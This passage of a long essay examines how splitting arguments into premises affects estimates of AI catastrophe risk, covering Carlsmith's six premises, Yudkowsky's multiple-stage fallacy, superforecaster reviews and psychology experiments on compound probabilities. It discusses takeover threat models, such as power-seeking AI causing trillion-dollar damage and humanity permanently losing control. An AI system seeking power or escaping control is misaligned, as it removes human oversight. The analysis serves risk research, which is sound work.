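The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lists three premises that the book defends at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. It then identifies two more, which it describes as equally important but barely argued. A reader who gave the book's conclusion a single probability, without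 splitting it into premises, could easily overlook these two.

### How pessimists can make the same mistakes

Splitting an argument can make safety look improbable too. Suppose someone says that 24 things will change when AI systems become more capable than people, and that developers' safety methods must handle every one. If each change has a 95% chance of going well, multiplying gives a 29% chance that they all do. For the overall chance to be 90%, each would need 99.6%, which few people would claim for an untested technology. But a method that has handled the first ten changes is probably a good one, so its chance of handling the eleventh should be higher than 95%.

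Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, gives an example of how multiplying probabilities can also lead to careless pessimism. If someone divides the next century into years and thinks a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each year, they will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone.

Pessimists can also exaggerate by listing routes to disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes people who slightly overestimate the probability of each route and then add the probabilities together. Ten routes at 10% each add up to 100%, but the chance of at least one occurring is about 65% if the routes are independent and 10% if they always occur together. According to the post, people rarely add the probabilities explicitly. They more often call the case for an outcome "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and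 leave readers to assume that the total is large.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways humanity might avoid destruction:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Some AI systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

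AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failing. The three philosophers count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction, and they consider the next few thousand years. Their estimates therefore aren't comparable with Carlsmith's, which covers the period up to 2070.

One advantage of this approach is that optimists have to say how they expect humanity to survive, instead of just calling disaster stories speculative. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who sees no significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these survival stories. But a low risk estimate requires less confidence than that suggests. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. To get the risk below 1%, each would need about a 68% chance, which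 doesn't sound extreme, although it is a lot to expect of a ban that must last for thousands of years.

Starting from survival also doesn't answer Soares's objection. Catastrophe still requires four things to all happen, so giving each a middling probability still makes the risk look small.

Two commentators thought the method was biased, but in opposite directions. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argued that it overestimates the risk by leaving out other ways to survive. For example, if there are many superhuman systems, the ones on humanity's side might restrain the rest. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argued that relationships between the four layers of safety make the risk higher than it first appears to someone with no reason to favour any outcome. For instance, governments too divided to agree on a ban may also be too divided to oversee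 AI properly.

Cappelen and colleagues accepted Dung's extra story and agreed that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubted that the limit was far too high. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You consider illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and although you may have missed something, your friend probably won't stay away for a reason you never thought of. The comparison is too generous to their method, because we know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has seen a species deal with machines more capable than itself.

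Dung suggested using both methods, with the survival stories giving an upper limit and arguments like Carlsmith's giving a lower one. These limits are only as reliable as the probability estimates behind them. If Grossi is right that people treat the four safeguards as too independent when estimating their probabilities, even the supposed upper limit could be too low.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

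The dispute returned when Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated the risk in five stages. The table lists each stage as something that has to go wrong.

| Stage, given the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI that could seize power | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
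| People don't shut it down after near-misses | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI is able to defeat humanity | 80% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He added that people also make the opposite mistake, forgetting to multiply probabilities when an argument depends on many things being true. He called it insane that the risk was as high as 2.6% and urged readers to work on AI safety.

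In his reply, Harms accused Bentham's Bulldog of all three mistakes Yudkowsky had described. Bentham's Bulldog had defended his doubts partly by taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out. Harms objected that the later stages require imagining a very particular world, for which there are no similar cases. He also listed routes to catastrophe that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many well-behaved ones, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI outcompetes people.

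Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and, separately, the risk from misuse at 8%. Quoting 2.6% as his probability of an AI catastrophe therefore leaves out most of the risk he described.

It is harder to tell whether he conditioned enough. He gave ordinary training and the more sophisticated methods the same 70% chance of success, although if ordinary training failed, that would be evidence that alignment is hard. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each kind of method works 95% of the time when alignment is easy and 45% when it is hard, each still has a 70% chance overall. But the chance that both fail is 15% instead of 9%, and the final figure rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. He could reply that he had already allowed for this and would otherwise have given the more sophisticated methods more than 70%. Either way, the correction is much too small to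 explain why Harms and his colleagues are so much more worried.

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "ordinary training". In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms took it to mean only reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. A commenter pointed out that the review had defined the term as roughly the methods that companies use now. Harms accepted that much of his section on ordinary training might fail as a result.

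### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The longest of these calculations is about timing. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the probability at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less, and that is already deployed at scale. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, so he was not hostile to AI, and he had a strong record in forecasting competitions.

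| Step by 2043, given the earlier ones | Probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
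| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and considered whether they had missed other routes or failed to condition each probability on the earlier steps. They thought they had done neither, because they had kept the steps general and some of their conditional figures differed a good deal from their unconditional ones. For example, they expected progress towards transformative AI to speed up the building of chip factories but also to make war and heavy regulation more likely.

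A long comment on the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* called its estimate needlessly conjunctive. The commenter compared it to adding up five independent random quantities, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but the chance that their total is above average is 1 in 2, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. In the same way, very efficient software could make up for slow progress in hardware.

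The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which accounts for dependence between the premises but still leaves out cases where one part falls short and another compensates. The commenter conceded that the authors' cost step already combines software with hardware, so the objection about compensation applies less to that step's 16% than to the other figures.

Events have since made the first two steps look much more likely, for much the same reasons that they have largely settled Carlsmith's first premise. But opinion on timing has been unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, after which many experts in early 2026 suddenly predicted that AI would soon begin improving itself at an explosive rate. Sanders also had good reason to doubt the second step, because self-driving cars have taken much longer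 than teenagers to learn to drive. Progress on software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, is weaker evidence about skills that a machine must learn in the physical world.

The 16% for running costs matters most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based it on estimates that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. Current models do a programmer's work with far less computation than that. This makes the cheaper end of their range more plausible, though it doesn't establish what a machine would need for every human job.

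Raising the first two steps to 95% each only increases the total to 1.5%. Also raising the cost step to 80% brings it to 7.5%, and raising chips and electricity to 80% as well brings it to 13%. Other people would choose other figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that getting above 10% required probabilities that felt unreasonably high, but three and a half years later, the ones used here don't feel that way.

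Even if the first three steps and the expansion of chips and electricity were certain, the other six steps would limit the total probability to 23%. But if the earlier probabilities changed, those six would have to change too. A depression that delays AI by five years would prevent transformative AI by 2043 if it was otherwise due in 2041, but not if it was due in 2031. The authors accepted that, similarly, their second step becomes more of an obstacle the later the algorithms arrive. Sanders roughly guessed 3% for 2053, and the authors estimated 41% for 2100, so their answer depended heavily on how much time was left after the main inventions.

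Deliberate delay is one obstacle that may have become more likely. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists a statement in which more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development. But a slowdown would have to last a long time to keep transformative AI from arriving before 2043, and developing ways to slow down wouldn't guarantee an agreement to use them.

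### Testing whether a decomposition is fair

These structural tests can show whether the answer depends on how someone split the argument into premises, though they can't show that the probabilities are right.

1. *Work out the confidence you would need.* For the conclusion to be 50% likely, the steps must average about 89% if there are six and 93% if there are ten. If you would never give figures that high on the subject, use fewer steps.
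2. *Compare conditional and unconditional figures.* Before judging a step, describe the world in which all the earlier ones have come true and say what probably caused them. If your probability is the same as it would have been without that exercise, you need a reason why the earlier steps make no difference.
3. *Let each step fail.* Suppose one step is false and ask whether the conclusion could still be true, perhaps because something else made up for the failure. Add the probability of those cases, or remove the step if the conclusion never needed it.
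4. *Have someone else estimate a shorter version.* Carlsmith and Soares each compared a long version with a short one, but each supplied both sets of numbers. A second person who hasn't seen the first answer can't make the two agree.
5. *Build the opposite case in the same way.* Each product is a minimum for its own side. If the two minimums add up to more than 100%, at least one figure is wrong. If they add up to much less, most of the answer depends on cases that neither side has described. Carlsmith's 5.1% for catastrophe and Soares's illustrative 22.5% for survival leave 72% unaccounted for.
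6. *Check that each step could turn out to be false.* *Are we locked into p(doom)?* separates claims about the present, forecasts, and definitions that people state as if they were facts, and argues that definitions can't have probabilities. It puts "Sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals" in the last group. Researchers could test that claim if they first agreed on what counts as sufficiently capable. Until they do, someone who says 30% and someone who says 90% may only be using the words differently.

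The ten-step estimate for 2043 does worse on these tests than Carlsmith's argument. It has more steps, and several of them are delays that would matter only if AI development was already behind schedule. Most of Carlsmith's premises are hard to remove, because nearly any scenario in which AI systems take power from humanity includes serious damage and a permanent loss of control. His argument does worst on the second test, because he suspected that his 40% for premise 5 was too low for a world in which AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Raising it to 80% would double his total to about 10%.

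## Experiments on whether splitting a question improves the answer

Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy is partly a psychological claim that people make an outcome look too unlikely when they judge it one step at a time. Psychologists have studied judgments of compound events for more than fifty years, and many of their experiments found the opposite error, with people judging outcomes too likely. Splitting a question sometimes made that error worse. The result depends heavily on whether the parts are steps that must all happen or alternatives that would each be enough.

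### Judging a chain as a whole

For *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people choices between bets. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe three of them in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In each bet, the player draws marbles from a bag, putting each one back before drawing again.

| To win, the player must draw | Chance of winning |
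|---|---|
| A red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| At least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second and the second to the third, so they chose the worse bet both times. Tversky and Kahneman thought people started from the chance of success on a single draw, 90% or 10%, and didn't adjust it far enough. The same mistake would lead people to overestimate the chance that a plan with many stages will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that a reactor with many essential parts will fail.

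The size of the error probably varies with the kind of question. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with one-off ones, and causally linked events with unconnected ones. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

People also overestimate the probability of a chain when they estimate the odds of each part themselves. In 1976 Robert Wyer asked people how likely someone was to have one attribute, another attribute, and both. Their estimates of the probability of having both were close to the product of their other two estimates, but consistently higher. Some of the excess could be reasonable if people thought one attribute made the other more likely.

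These results suggest another explanation for why Soares's figures for six premises gave a lower overall probability than his figures for three. Each premise in the three-premise version includes more, and people tend to overestimate the probability of claims that combine several things, so his 77% for that version may have been too high.

### Splitting an event into alternatives

Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people tend to judge an event more likely when its description is more detailed. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. This is the unpacking effect, the tendency to give an event's parts a larger total probability than the event as a whole.

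Their explanation, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is:

s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support, because the parts bring to mind possibilities that people had overlooked. Suppose a traveller's support for "my flight will be late" is 2 and for "it will be on time" is 8, which gives a 20% chance of being late. A friend then asks about bad weather, a mechanical fault and a missing crew, and each gets a support of 1. Support for lateness is now 3, so its probability rises to 3/11, or 27%. Under the theory, splitting the alternative lowers the probability. If the friend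 had instead listed reasons why the flight might be on time and raised that support from 8 to 10, the probability of lateness would have fallen to 17%.

Tversky and Koehler tested whether the effect arises only because people take a detailed list as a hint that the event is common. They asked each participant what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the participant's phone number. A phone number gives no hint about family size, but the average answers for the ten digits still added up to more than 100%. Expertise didn't prevent the effect, since doctors at Stanford also showed it when they assessed a hypothetical emergency patient.

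Splitting a question can change the answer a lot. Mandel and colleagues describe two experiments that David Mandel published in 2005, in which students forecast terrorism. Some judged the chance of any attack, while others judged the chance of an attack by al-Qaeda and, separately, the chance of one by people with no connection to it. The two separate forecasts added up to 2.4 times the single one. The total can reasonably exceed the single forecast, because both kinds of attack could happen. But neither kind can be more likely than an attack of any kind, so the total should never be more than twice the single forecast.

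Leaving out part of a list causes a related problem. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their earlier experiment with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to list the ways a system can fail. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many failures out of 100 each branch would cause. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. One shortened version left out the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief.

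Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "other". Those who saw the shortened tree should have put 46.8% there, to cover the missing branches, but they put only about twice as much there as the first group. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The original paper, which *Fault Trees* (2012) reprints, also reports that people thought a branch was more important when it was split into two.

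The experiment tested whether people gave consistent answers across versions of the tree. It didn't compare those answers with repair records, so it doesn't show which version produced better estimates. For AI, it suggests that people allow too little for routes to catastrophe that are left out of an argument. Carlsmith raised his estimate by only a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes in which one of his premises is false. If he had described five such routes and judged each separately, he would probably have added more, and possibly too much.

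Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that experts on politics also inflate probabilities when they work through scenarios. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts considered detailed futures for a country, such as Canada staying together or breaking up. The more scenarios they explored, the more total probability they assigned, until it exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest in experts who drew on many ideas instead of one big theory, although they were usually the better forecasters. They could imagine how almost any scenario might come about, so they assigned too high a probability to too many of them.

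This is awkward for intelligence agencies, because RAND found alternative scenarios in their papers more often than any other structured technique. Scenarios can still help a policymaker prepare for surprises, but people's probability estimates may be worse after the exercise than before it.

### How caution can push an estimate either way

Bar-Hillel's participants judged a chain as a whole, which leads most people to overestimate it. Yudkowsky's complaint is about the method Carlsmith used, which is to judge each step and then multiply. Multiplying removes the error of adjusting too little, but any error in the steps carries through to the product.

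One such error is a reluctance to give extreme probabilities. Suppose a burglar has a 50% chance of getting into a museum. One guard lists six things that must all go right for the burglar, such as getting over the wall and avoiding the cameras. Another lists six weaknesses, such as an unlocked window, any of which would let him in. Both lists can be accurate. If each step has an 89% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all six is 50%. If each weakness has an 11% chance of being there when the earlier ones aren't, the chance of at least one is also 50%.

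Now suppose both guards are cautious and move every figure nine percentage points towards the middle.

| List | Accurate figure for each item | Correct total | Cautious figure for each item | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six steps must happen | 89% | 50% | 80% | 26% |
| Any of six weaknesses is enough | 11% | 50% | 20% | 74% |

The guards have the same evidence and the same habit, but one concludes that a burglary is unlikely and the other that it is likely. Neither figure looks unreasonable. The error on each item is small, but it always goes in the same direction, so the errors build up.

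This explains how Soares could complain that Carlsmith's steps made catastrophe look too unlikely, while other critics complained that lists of routes to disaster make it look too likely. Both could be right about cautious people. But people are sometimes overconfident, and someone who gives 95% to steps that deserve 89% will make the opposite errors, overestimating the probability that every step in a chain holds and underestimating the probability that at least one of several alternatives happens.

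### When splitting made estimates more accurate

All this shows that people's answers change with the form of the question. To find out which form is better, researchers need questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated several components, which the researchers multiplied together to get an answer.

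The table gives the average error as a ratio. A ratio of 1 would be perfect, and a ratio of 2 means an estimate was typically twice or half the true value.

| Quantity (for the US unless stated) | Direct estimate | Split estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
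| Area in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |

The first four answers are about 4,000 or less, and the other six are in the millions or billions. Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that people should split a question only if the answer is very uncertain and extreme, and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

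The reported improvement of roughly twentyfold for large numbers comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other, which isn't a good way to compare ratios. Dividing them gives a typical improvement of about fourfold, which is still large. The evidence that splitting does harm is weaker than it looks, because splitting made estimates significantly worse only for the question about Argentine immigrants, and it made them significantly better for the question about the coin.

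A question about immigration from Argentina shows how splitting can go wrong. The true answer was 2,800 people a year, but the components included the population of the United States, and participants' median estimate of that was wrong by a factor of about two. The split replaced a modest number with one that was harder to estimate. The researchers had expected participants to know the population and were surprised that they didn't.

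MacGregor and Armstrong also warn about errors that go in the same direction. Multiplying two components that are each 20% too high makes the answer 44% too high, and multiplying six that are each 20% too low gives about a quarter of the correct figure. If some components are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel out, which is one of the main reasons to split a question.

Splitting the question did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

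These experiments tested estimates of quantities, so applying their results to a chain of conditional probabilities is a large extrapolation. MacGregor and Armstrong thought the same reasoning should hold for very small numbers, such as the chance of dying of botulism next year, but they didn't test any. If it does, splitting the question is more likely to help someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million than someone who is unsure whether it is 5% or 20%.

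The requirement that the parts be easier than the whole is a useful test for Carlsmith's argument. Whether powerful planning systems are feasible is easier to judge than whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because there is evidence about feasibility. It is less clear that people can more easily judge whether humanity would lose power after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who has to imagine that world in detail may have no better basis for estimating that probability than for estimating the overall probability of catastrophe.

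### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon allow a better test, because the best of them now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), 17 entries ranked above superforecasters on the benchmark's preliminary leaderboard, which covers questions drawn from datasets. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was slightly less accurate than prediction markets on a harder set of questions. But rankings like these score only finished forecasts, so they don't show whether splitting a question improved them.

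Some of these systems reason in steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes one that gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, citing a "conjunctive chain of requirements". For example, more than 200 viruses cause colds, and the developer's timetable left little time for trials and mass adoption. Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of reasoning, but a single outcome in 2040 won't show whether 7% was too low.

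Researchers could ask the same model for a direct probability, for a chain of steps that must all happen, and for a list of alternative routes. They could then score all three methods on thousands of questions that resolve within months. Unlike a person, a model can answer each time without remembering its earlier answers. The results would still apply mainly to short-term questions, and a model might not avoid extreme numbers as people do.

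### What superforecasters made of the six premises

The closest test on AI risk comes from Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others added their own forecasts. Good Judgment took the median of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

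| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Product of superforecasters' figures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful planning systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
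| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
| All six, as each reported it | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. These were that people would be able to build dangerous systems, would have reasons to build them, and would find safe ones much harder to make. They differed from him over whether those systems would then do enormous damage and take permanent control, with the biggest gap on premise 5, where their probability was an eighth of his.

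That 5% is an extreme answer, so a reluctance to give extreme numbers can't explain why their total is so low. They could still have failed to condition enough, by picturing today's world instead of one in which AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. Good Judgment asked forecasters in its survey whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly, which at least drew their attention to the problem.

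Their reported total of 1% is about five times the product of their medians. This doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people judge two steps. The first gives 50% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 50%, and the third gives 10% and 10%. Their products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so the median product is 5%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. Overestimating the chain as a whole, as in the marble bets, could also produce the gap.

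The superforecasters also answered some questions without splitting them into premises. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together those figures imply a 2.4% chance of both.

The 6% estimate can be consistent with 1% by 2070, because it covers another 130 years. If all of the 1% came from futures with AGI by 2070, the risk by that date in those futures would be 2.5%, leaving 3.5 percentage points for the following 130 years. Using the 0.2% product instead of 1% would put more than nine-tenths of the 6% after 2070. With either figure, the superforecasters expected most of the risk to come after Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, so quoting their 1% as the total risk from AI leaves most of it out.

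Their 80% for powerful planning systems by 2070 is harder to reconcile with their 40% for AGI by the same date. The two estimates are consistent, since a system could beat the best humans at science or hacking without matching people at everything, but Carlsmith wondered whether that difference justified such a large gap.

Recent progress affects the two sets of answers differently. Raising the first two premises to 100% increases the 1% estimate only to about 1.4%, because the superforecasters had already thought both premises likely. But if AGI by 2070 is now close to certain, the implied risk by 2200 rises from 2.4% to nearly 6%, which was their estimate given AGI by 2070. They might revise that estimate too, since they made it for futures in which AGI could arrive as late as 2070.

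Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to the forecasters on premise 6, because it is largely a moral question. If we replace the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% and keep their other judgments, their overall estimate rises from 1% to about 2.4%, which is roughly half of Carlsmith's estimate instead of a fifth.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little. He said the reviewers' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate at least a little, because he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher.

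His first reason is weaker than it sounds. Carlsmith suggested that much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations, and that good forecasters might have their greatest advantage there. If so, their written arguments could look unimpressive even if their estimates were good. His doubt about long-range questions is more convincing, because nobody has shown that skill at forecasting months or a few years ahead extends to questions about 2070.

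We can't tell from the review how splitting the question affected the answer, because no comparable group estimated the risk by 2070 without seeing the premises. The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament are a rough comparison, since they answered without the six premises. The dates and definitions differ, but their estimates of AI risk were also low, so the six steps are probably not the main reason for the 1% estimate.

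A better comparison would also vary the premises. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing another person's decomposition and filling in your own probabilities, as the superforecasters did with Carlsmith's. If some of them had first written their own premises, we could see how much his choice of premises affected their answers.

### Conditional trees

There is a way to split a question that doesn't require every part to come true. For any event C, the probability of an outcome U is:

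P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C)

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a serious AI incident by 2030, a 30% chance of extinction if it happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of extinction is (20% × 30%) + (80% × 5%) = 6% + 4% = 10%. This sum includes every route to extinction, because the second term covers all futures in which the incident doesn't happen.

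In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this structure to look for events that would change people's minds about AI. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and had at least a 10% chance of happening. For some events, that chance was conditional on an earlier event in the tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

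Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen. These estimates give each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. An event scores low if it would change forecasters' views a lot but almost certainly won't happen, or if it will probably happen but wouldn't change their views.

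The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the researchers' questions were on average nine times as informative. Among those that resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Question | Share of the maximum possible value |
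|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| An AI system seeks power and its developers have to try to disable it | 1.59% |
| Best question from the forecasting platforms: success at aligning superintelligent AI | 0.28% |

Even the best question would provide only about a sixteenth of the possible information. This is consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where no question came close to settling the disagreement.

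The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, which are close to Carlsmith's fourth premise. The experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning advanced AI, which are closer to his third. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because so few people took part. If the difference is real, it suggests that more alignment research would reassure experts but, whatever it found, would do little to change superforecasters' minds.

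The method measures how much people expect to learn, so its scores depend on the same kind of conditional judgment that people find hard in the six-premise argument. The eight superforecasters made many of these judgments very quickly, often about tiny probabilities. They might not react to a real disaster as they predicted, especially if imagining a surprise changes people's views less than seeing one, as Yudkowsky thinks.

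*Conditional Trees* (2024), a question series on the public forecasting site Metaculus, invites anyone to forecast the chance of extinction by 2100, the chance of each of four of the most informative events, and the chance of extinction if each event does or does not happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as questions begin to resolve in 2030, to test whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

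## Correcting and combining estimates after they are made

Most structured techniques try to change how analysts think, but analysts' estimates can also be corrected afterwards with a formula. Mandel and colleagues tried this on the probabilities from their trial with 50 British analysts, half of whom had used ACH without becoming more accurate. The formulas removed more than half of the error.

### Making the numbers add up

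Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Coherentization replaces them with the nearest set of probabilities that adds up to 1, measured by straight-line distance with the four numbers as coordinates. This usually means subtracting an equal share of the surplus from each number. Here, subtracting 0.05 from each gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. The distance between the original and corrected sets is √(4 × 0.05²), or 0.10, which also measures how incoherent the original answers were.

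This correction cut the analysts' mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15 without using any information about the right answer, because so much of the error came from probabilities that added up to far more than 1. Dividing each probability by the total is simpler and did slightly better, with an error of 0.13, though one problem with one set of right answers can't show which method is better in general. Neither method moves a tribe above one that the analyst rated more likely, so an analyst who ranked the wrong tribe first still has it first after the correction.

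Recalibration can correct underconfident forecasts by making them more extreme, for example by treating 70% as 90%. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence in intelligence forecasts this way, but they had a record of past forecasts to work from, and nobody has such a record for AI catastrophe.

### Averaging the analysts

Mandel and colleagues then averaged the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61% below its starting value. Most of the gain came from the first few analysts. Adding a second analyst helped, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. The researchers also tried giving more weight to coherent analysts, so that someone who had answered 50% for every tribe would count only 8% as much as someone whose answers added up. This did slightly worse than a plain average.

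They warn against crediting all of this to the wisdom of crowds, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Averaging gets rid of wild guesses even when there is no knowledge behind them. The average of many random answers, once adjusted, is close to 25% for each tribe, which has an error of only about 0.13. The analysts' final error of 0.09 is also barely better than the roughly 0.10 that anyone could have achieved by copying the tribes' population shares.

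The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that the analysts knew something. As the groups grew, the analysts' average ranked the tribes more accurately, while the average of the random answers did not improve.

### Why coherent estimates of AI risk can be wrong together

Coherentization can correct little when the question is simply whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who says 5% implies a 95% chance that it won't, and the two already add up to 100%. The British analysts' two estimates also added up to about 100% on average when the question was only whether the man was friendly or hostile.

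The method has more to reconcile when someone estimates the same thing twice, as Soares did when he got 77% from three premises and 69% from six. A formula would give a figure between the two, even though he thought the right one was higher than both.

Averaging can't fix errors that people share. If forecasters' errors are equally large and any two of them have a correlation of r, the typical error of an average of n forecasts is √(r + (1 − r)/n) times that of one forecast. For 50 forecasters, that is 14% if the errors are uncorrelated and 71% if the correlation is 0.5, in which case recruiting thousands more people would hardly lower it. People who estimate AI risk have read many of the same arguments and often one another's estimates, so a high correlation seems likely. Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament have already shared an error about AI. They gave a 2.3% chance to the mathematics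 result that AI achieved in July 2025, and pooling their forecasts didn't correct it.

The result also depends on the kind of average. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%. If we convert both to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, we get 1.7%. Both answers are coherent, and we can't test which method works better because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare them against.

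### Simulating uncertain premises

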